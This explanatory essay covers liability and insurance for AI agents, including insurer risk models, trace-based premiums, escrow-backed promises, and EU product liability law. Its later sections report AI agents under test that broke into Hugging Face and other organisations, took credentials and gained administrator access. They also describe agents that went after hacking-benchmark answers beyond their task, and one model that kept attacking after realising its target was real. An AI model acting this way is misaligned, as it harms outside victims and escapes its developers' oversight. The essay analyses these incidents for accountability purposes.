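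Over 80% of AI deployments depend on just three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues. This is a serious problem for insurers, who rely on losses happening to different customers at different times. Xu and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. In any year there is a chance q of a shared failure. The average loss per customer is S in such a year and I in an ordinary one. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of its average loss per customer doesn't fall to zero but approaches

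> q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Suppose q is 1%, I is $1,000 and S is $50,000. The expected loss per customer is $1,490, and the standard deviation stays near $4,900 no matter how many customers the insurer has. With 10,000 customers, the insurer loses $10 million in an ordinary year and $500 million in a bad year.

Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model providers, at least while nobody can insure them properly. That is prudent, but it gives insurers little financial interest in how well the models that most agents run on are tested. The furniture maker's provider could pass every test, then start paying the wrong suppliers the next day because of a model update. The insurer wouldn't pay, and under standard terms the model provider would owe at most a year's fees.

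For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care how well the others test their models.

### Whether insurers reduce harm

Trout was more cautious about insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), which argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers prevent more of it than they cause through moral hazard. AIUC employed Trout but didn't fund the research.

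Insurance can make companies more careful only if something is making them too careless, such as a lack of assets, a race for market share or overconfident founders. Insurers must also be able and willing to correct that carelessness, which depends on the kind of risk, who buys and sells the cover, and how the insurers compete.

Trout expects insurance to do much more to prevent catastrophes than to prevent small losses or faulty products, because customers already punish companies for the latter two. By that reasoning, policies like ElevenLabs', which mostly cover everyday mistakes, would do less to prevent harm. However, customers don't punish hidden errors such as the false refund rule, and insurers miss many of these too, as with Crosby's contracts.

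Trout finds plenty of carelessness among developers of the most advanced models that insurers could correct, but doubts that insurers will do so unprompted. The risks are new and change quickly, and insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers. A rich developer can also use a captive, an insurance company it owns, which leaves no outsider with money at stake in the developer's safety. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this.

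Trout wants governments to require these developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer or mutual, and to forbid them from relying on pure captives. Trout thinks requiring them to buy broad but shallow cover would be worse.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarises, concludes that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. They competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance further attacks. The market still grew to nearly $15 billion a year, so insurers can evidently build a large business without making their customers much safer.

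CSIS also claims that cyber insurers' demands determined companies' security practices. Both this claim and the critical account can be true if companies did what insurers asked and insurers asked for too little. As CSIS describes it, the critical account is based on how insurers behaved, not on a comparison of break-ins at insured and uninsured companies.

One advantage AIUC has over those insurers is that it tests the agent itself rather than relying only on a questionnaire. Competition could remove that advantage. If a provider had to pay $60,000 for AIUC's required tests and a $100,000 premium, a rival insurer could charge $130,000, require no tests and still save the provider $30,000. The provider would choose AIUC only if the certificate brought in business or if claims eventually forced the rival to raise its price.

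### Prices based on what the agent does

Xu and colleagues propose setting premiums from an agent's traces, the logs of its actions. Their program sorts each action into a class, such as reading a file, deleting data or making a payment. It then scores the action on how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the agent caused it, and multiplies the result by how hard the action is to undo. Releasing a payment therefore scores much higher than reading an invoice, which scores almost nothing.

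The program combines the scores with the customer's circumstances to estimate the insurer's expected payment for a task:

> L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v measures how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy's limit. Suppose a $40,000 payment has a 0.1% chance of leading to a claim, and v is 0.8. If the customer bears 10% of the loss, the deductible is $5,000 and the limit is $100,000, the insurer's expected payout is about $25.

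Experts who reviewed 300 of the program's loss estimates accepted 295 unchanged. This suggests the rules are reasonable, but not that they would match real claims, which hardly exist yet. The risk score is a weak predictor. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, it rated a failed run riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred a score that a customer or claims adjuster could inspect.

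An accurate premium doesn't prevent losses by itself, so the score is also used to decide when a person should review an action before it happens. The person intervenes when the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of intervening. On 1,000 real coding logs, with losses assigned by a set of rules, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

A $5 review of the $40,000 payment would be worthwhile if it caught most of the errors. But the insurer would never pay to review a $200 invoice, because any loss would fall below the deductible. If the agent made thousands of small mistakes, the insurer's controls would not check for them, and the furniture maker would bear all the losses.

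### Money set aside for broken promises

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes an arrangement that needs no insurance company. The provider makes a promise that a computer can check, such as "the agent will pay only the accounts on this list", and records it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the provider can't secretly alter. The provider also deposits money in escrow. If the agent breaks the promise, the customer gets a fixed payment from the deposit.

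While the agent works, software records every tool it uses and sends the customer a signed digital fingerprint of the log, so later changes can be detected. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond. The provider has three days to give the full log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or altered, the customer wins automatically. Ordinary liability can give providers an incentive to keep poor records or hide them, and this rule removes much of it.

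Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of agent tasks, including τ³-bench, a successor to Sierra's customer-service test. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the customer's permission appeared only in ordinary conversation, where a simple program couldn't check it. When the researchers changed the agents to record authorisations and other security-relevant information explicitly, detection rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%.

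Because the payment is fixed in advance, it could exceed the customer's loss. For example, if half of all errors go unnoticed, paying $2,000 for each $1,000 error that is found would make up for the rest. But a generous payment attracts false claims. If a groundless claim has a 7.4% chance of winning $2,000, the bond must be about $160 to make filing it unprofitable. Customers may also trick an agent into breaking its promise, and Hua and colleagues would pay them anyway, because an agent should resist such tricks.

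The deposit limits what the provider can lose, much like a liability cap. A $20,000 deposit covers ten payments of $2,000, so if one faulty update harms 500 customers, 490 have to wait for the provider to add money. The system also depends on the provider installing the recording software honestly and on customers noticing that something went wrong.

It suits the furniture maker's largest risk quite well. A promise to pay only listed accounts would cover the $40,000 sent to a fraudster, and a clerk could find the violation by comparing the payments with the list. It would help the customer with the coat much less, because no simple program can check whether an agent described a shop's refund policy correctly in conversation.

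## The Hugging Face break-in and harm to people outside the contract

A warranty, a liability cap or an escrow deposit applies only to the parties that agreed to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI wasn't selling the agents' work to anyone, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test. To get compensation, Hugging Face would have to rely on tort law, legislation or OpenAI's goodwill.

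### The break-in and what came out later

The intrusion began around July 10 and spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but doesn't identify the system's owner. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to trace the intrusion to its own models, and the company disclosed their role on July 21.

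The agents got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Rooprai and Saini wrote in August that this and similar incidents had caused no reported damage, but they must still have cost the victims money, because investigating and repairing a break-in is expensive even when the intruder destroys nothing.

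OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had an answer OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed they needed more and kept going. An agent sold at a price per solved task could have the same difficulty giving up.

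OpenAI also missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how serious the problem was. Satter and Seetharaman (2026) report in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for 2 Months Before Major Hack* that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as May 13. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing led to the July break-in. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who discovered the probing, thinks catching it could have prevented what followed.

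Outsiders discovered much of the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used German programming wiki, and that agents had also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Ortutay, 2026, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*).

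### Victims who hadn't noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they mostly believed it. One older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

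Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't looked, its expected liability to them would probably have been close to zero. Even Hugging Face, which detected the intruder on its own, couldn't have named a defendant until OpenAI came forward. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September 10, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

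Anthropic attributes the three incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company whose test environments it was using. A victim could try to sue either company and leave the two to divide the loss. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that commitment does not cover compensation.

### What Hugging Face would have to prove

Even if Hugging Face had bought software from OpenAI, a warranty or service-level guarantee for that software wouldn't cover a break-in by other models during an internal test. But like the cyclist hit by a robotaxi, Hugging Face never agreed to a liability cap.

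The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so OpenAI couldn't shift liability to its agents. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and as a result caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Whether OpenAI was careless depends largely on what it could have foreseen. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the security executive Jack Nelson, who compares the problem to a tiger in an unlocked cage. The tiger's owner didn't intend the harm but knew it could happen. OpenAI could reply in good faith that nobody had seen an incident like this before. The warnings from May weaken that reply, and no laboratory can give it for a break-in that happens now.

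OpenAI's own report provides the best evidence of carelessness. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Suppose such monitoring costs $200,000 a year, and without it there is a 1-in-5 chance each year of a break-in that costs the victim $3 million. The expected harm is $600,000 a year, so a careful company would pay for the monitoring.

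The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Many American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't result from injury or property damage. If a court refused damages for Hugging Face's investigation costs on this ground, OpenAI would owe nothing for them even if it had been careless, so the $200,000 of monitoring wouldn't reduce the damages it owed.

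Under strict product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to prove that a product was defective. Plaintiffs already make both kinds of claim against OpenAI. In the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a woman suing over GPT-4o's responses to a user alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn. GPT-4o was on sale to the public, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is hard to describe it as a product that OpenAI put on the market.

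### Claims so far

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly demanded that OpenAI commit $100 million and publish the records of what its agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued, and no settlement or payment seems to have become public.

Hugging Face has good commercial reasons not to sue OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The two companies investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. But if victims prefer cooperating to suing, the threat of damages gives laboratories less reason to be careful.

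Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit which was not involved in the break-in, was the first to sue over it. On September 29, it filed a case against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer-crime law requires. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

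LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order could encourage testing more than damages would, because a court could require particular safeguards instead of leaving OpenAI to compare their cost with the likely claims. In November, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) also reported litigation over the incident.

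The Financial Times reported in October that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents "losing control", according to a summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026). One concern is directors' and officers' insurance, which covers a company's leaders when somebody sues them over how they ran it. Insurance executives think such policies might have to pay if people sue the heads of AI companies over their models' behavior.

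A victim's own insurer could become an important plaintiff if it paid for the repairs and took over the right to sue. It would have less reason than the victim to protect a business relationship, and no contract would limit what it could recover, as one would for the furniture maker's insurer. It would still find the case as hard to prove as the victim would.

The laboratories may have to pay large awards themselves. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI couldn't buy enough insurance against new AI risks to cover the lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Like an insurance exclusion, this should give a rich laboratory more reason to test.

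### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, will make some claims by people outside the contract much easier. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective ones. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

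A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. An AI model can count as a component of somebody else's product, so an injured person may be able to sue the model provider as well as the company that built the agent.

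The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, and good test records would help.

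Manufacturers can't contract out of this liability to an injured person, so the "as is" clauses and twelve-month caps in AI companies' standard terms won't block or reduce that person's claim. These terms may still affect how the companies in the supply chain later divide the compensation among themselves.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Compensation doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses.

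| Harm from defective AI software in the EU | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi injures a cyclist | Yes |
| An agent erases a family's photographs | Yes |
| An agent erases a freelance designer's client files | No, because she uses the data for work |
| An agent pays a fraudster from the furniture maker's account | No, because the victim is a company and the loss is financial |
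| A shopper relies on a false refund rule | No, because her loss is financial |
| Agents under test break into Hugging Face | No, because the victim is a company |

A claim by Hugging Face would fail for other reasons too. A manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service, and OpenAI had done neither with its prototype. Its GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the break-in, was on sale before December 9, so the older rules apply to it. A business in this position has to rely on the ordinary negligence law of whichever country's courts hear its case.

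The directive also doesn't cover services, so companies that sell finished work will have a reason to describe it as a service. A solicitor's advice isn't a product, even if she used AI to prepare it, although the AI software is. The directive doesn't cover information as such either. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the older rules to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. It held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be a harder case, because the software is a product but the answer looks a lot like information.

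A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped business victims more. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

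### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Compensation for Hugging Face's losses would also not cover the risk that a similar escape might one day do far more harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that some AI risks are uninsurable. No insurer or company, even the richest laboratory, could pay for the harm, and there might not even be a working court to award damages.

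Weil proposes to collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement here. He would also require developers to carry insurance and make them strictly liable by treating the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as courts have long treated blasting.

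In a simplified version, the punitive award after each smaller incident would be

> D = pH / q

where p is the annual chance of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and q is the annual chance of a smaller incident that leads to an award. Suppose H is $1 trillion and q is 1 in 5.

| Estimated annual chance of catastrophe | Punitive award per incident |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 million |
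| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million |

Nobody knows which row is right, and experts disagree by much more than a factor of 100. A regulator deciding how much safety to require faces the same uncertainty, so it isn't a reason to prefer regulation in principle. But a regulator can consult specialists and revise its rules, while a jury decides one case at a time.

American courts may also refuse such awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved $3 million in losses, that would suggest a ceiling of about $27 million, well below the award in two of the three rows.

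Others worry that developers would become too cautious. A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its work, such as the value to patients of a drug its models help discover, so making it pay for every risk could stop research that does more good than harm. This is a reasonable concern for AI in general, but a weak argument against the $200,000 of monitoring in the earlier example.

The most serious difficulty is that large awards penalize companies for looking for incidents. Anthropic found three that it could probably have kept quiet. At $50 million per incident, its review would have exposed it to $150 million in punitive damages. Weil's approach therefore needs a duty to report incidents and a penalty for hiding them that exceeds the award, as the Cruise case also suggested. Reducing the award for companies that report their own incidents would also help.

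The 2026 break-ins are stronger evidence for punitive damages than for strict liability. They were the kind of warning for which Weil wants punitive damages, since they did limited harm but showed that much worse was possible. But both laboratories identified ordinary precautions they had failed to take, so a court could perhaps have held them liable for negligence. Strict liability matters more when an agent escapes from a laboratory that took every precaution then known, or when a court can't tell whether it did.

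### What made the laboratories change

The laboratories started to change how they test and train models before anybody sued. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. By August 26, OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold. It now requires monitoring in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

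OpenAI is also expanding automatic graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and reward the agent for stopping when a task is impossible. This kind of grading is close to alignment verification. LASST sued a month after OpenAI described these changes.

A company can act because it expects a lawsuit, so the order of events doesn't rule out liability as a cause. But a company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have published less. In its report, OpenAI disclosed which warnings it missed and which monitor it failed to run, information that any future plaintiff could use.

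Reputation better explains the disclosures. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details within days of OpenAI's first statement. By August 7, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. Companies that buy agents also have an obvious interest in whether the supplier can control those agents. Concern for reputation helped the small wikis less, because their owners had little power to embarrass anyone until researchers took up the story.

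OpenAI also had a simpler reason to act. Its agents had attacked the company itself, gaining full administrator access to one of its research clusters. Better containment would protect OpenAI's own property even if it never paid outsiders anything. That incentive is absent when an agent harms only outsiders.

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the EU's AI Act has let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 15 times what Delangue asked for. Some lawyers argue that the Commission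 has no authority over this kind of testing because the Act exempts research.

The US government prefers to rely on liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that senior officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent think existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October, a federal task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately but didn't specify what would happen if they failed to. Eastland notes that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Until courts set more, developers can't easily work out how much testing the law requires.

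The most promising change is that both companies have given outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

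OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. By then the companies faced lawsuits, questions from the Commission and months of bad publicity, so no one can say which mattered most.

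Embedded assessors could find harms that people outside the contract never notice, provided the assessors can see the records of internal tests. They are somewhat less independent than the bank examiners they have been compared to, because a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate the scope of their work. Liability could eventually make it harder for laboratories to abandon the arrangement. If most large laboratories let outsiders check their tests, a court could treat one that refused as careless, and a victim's lawyer would ask to see what the assessors had reported at the others.
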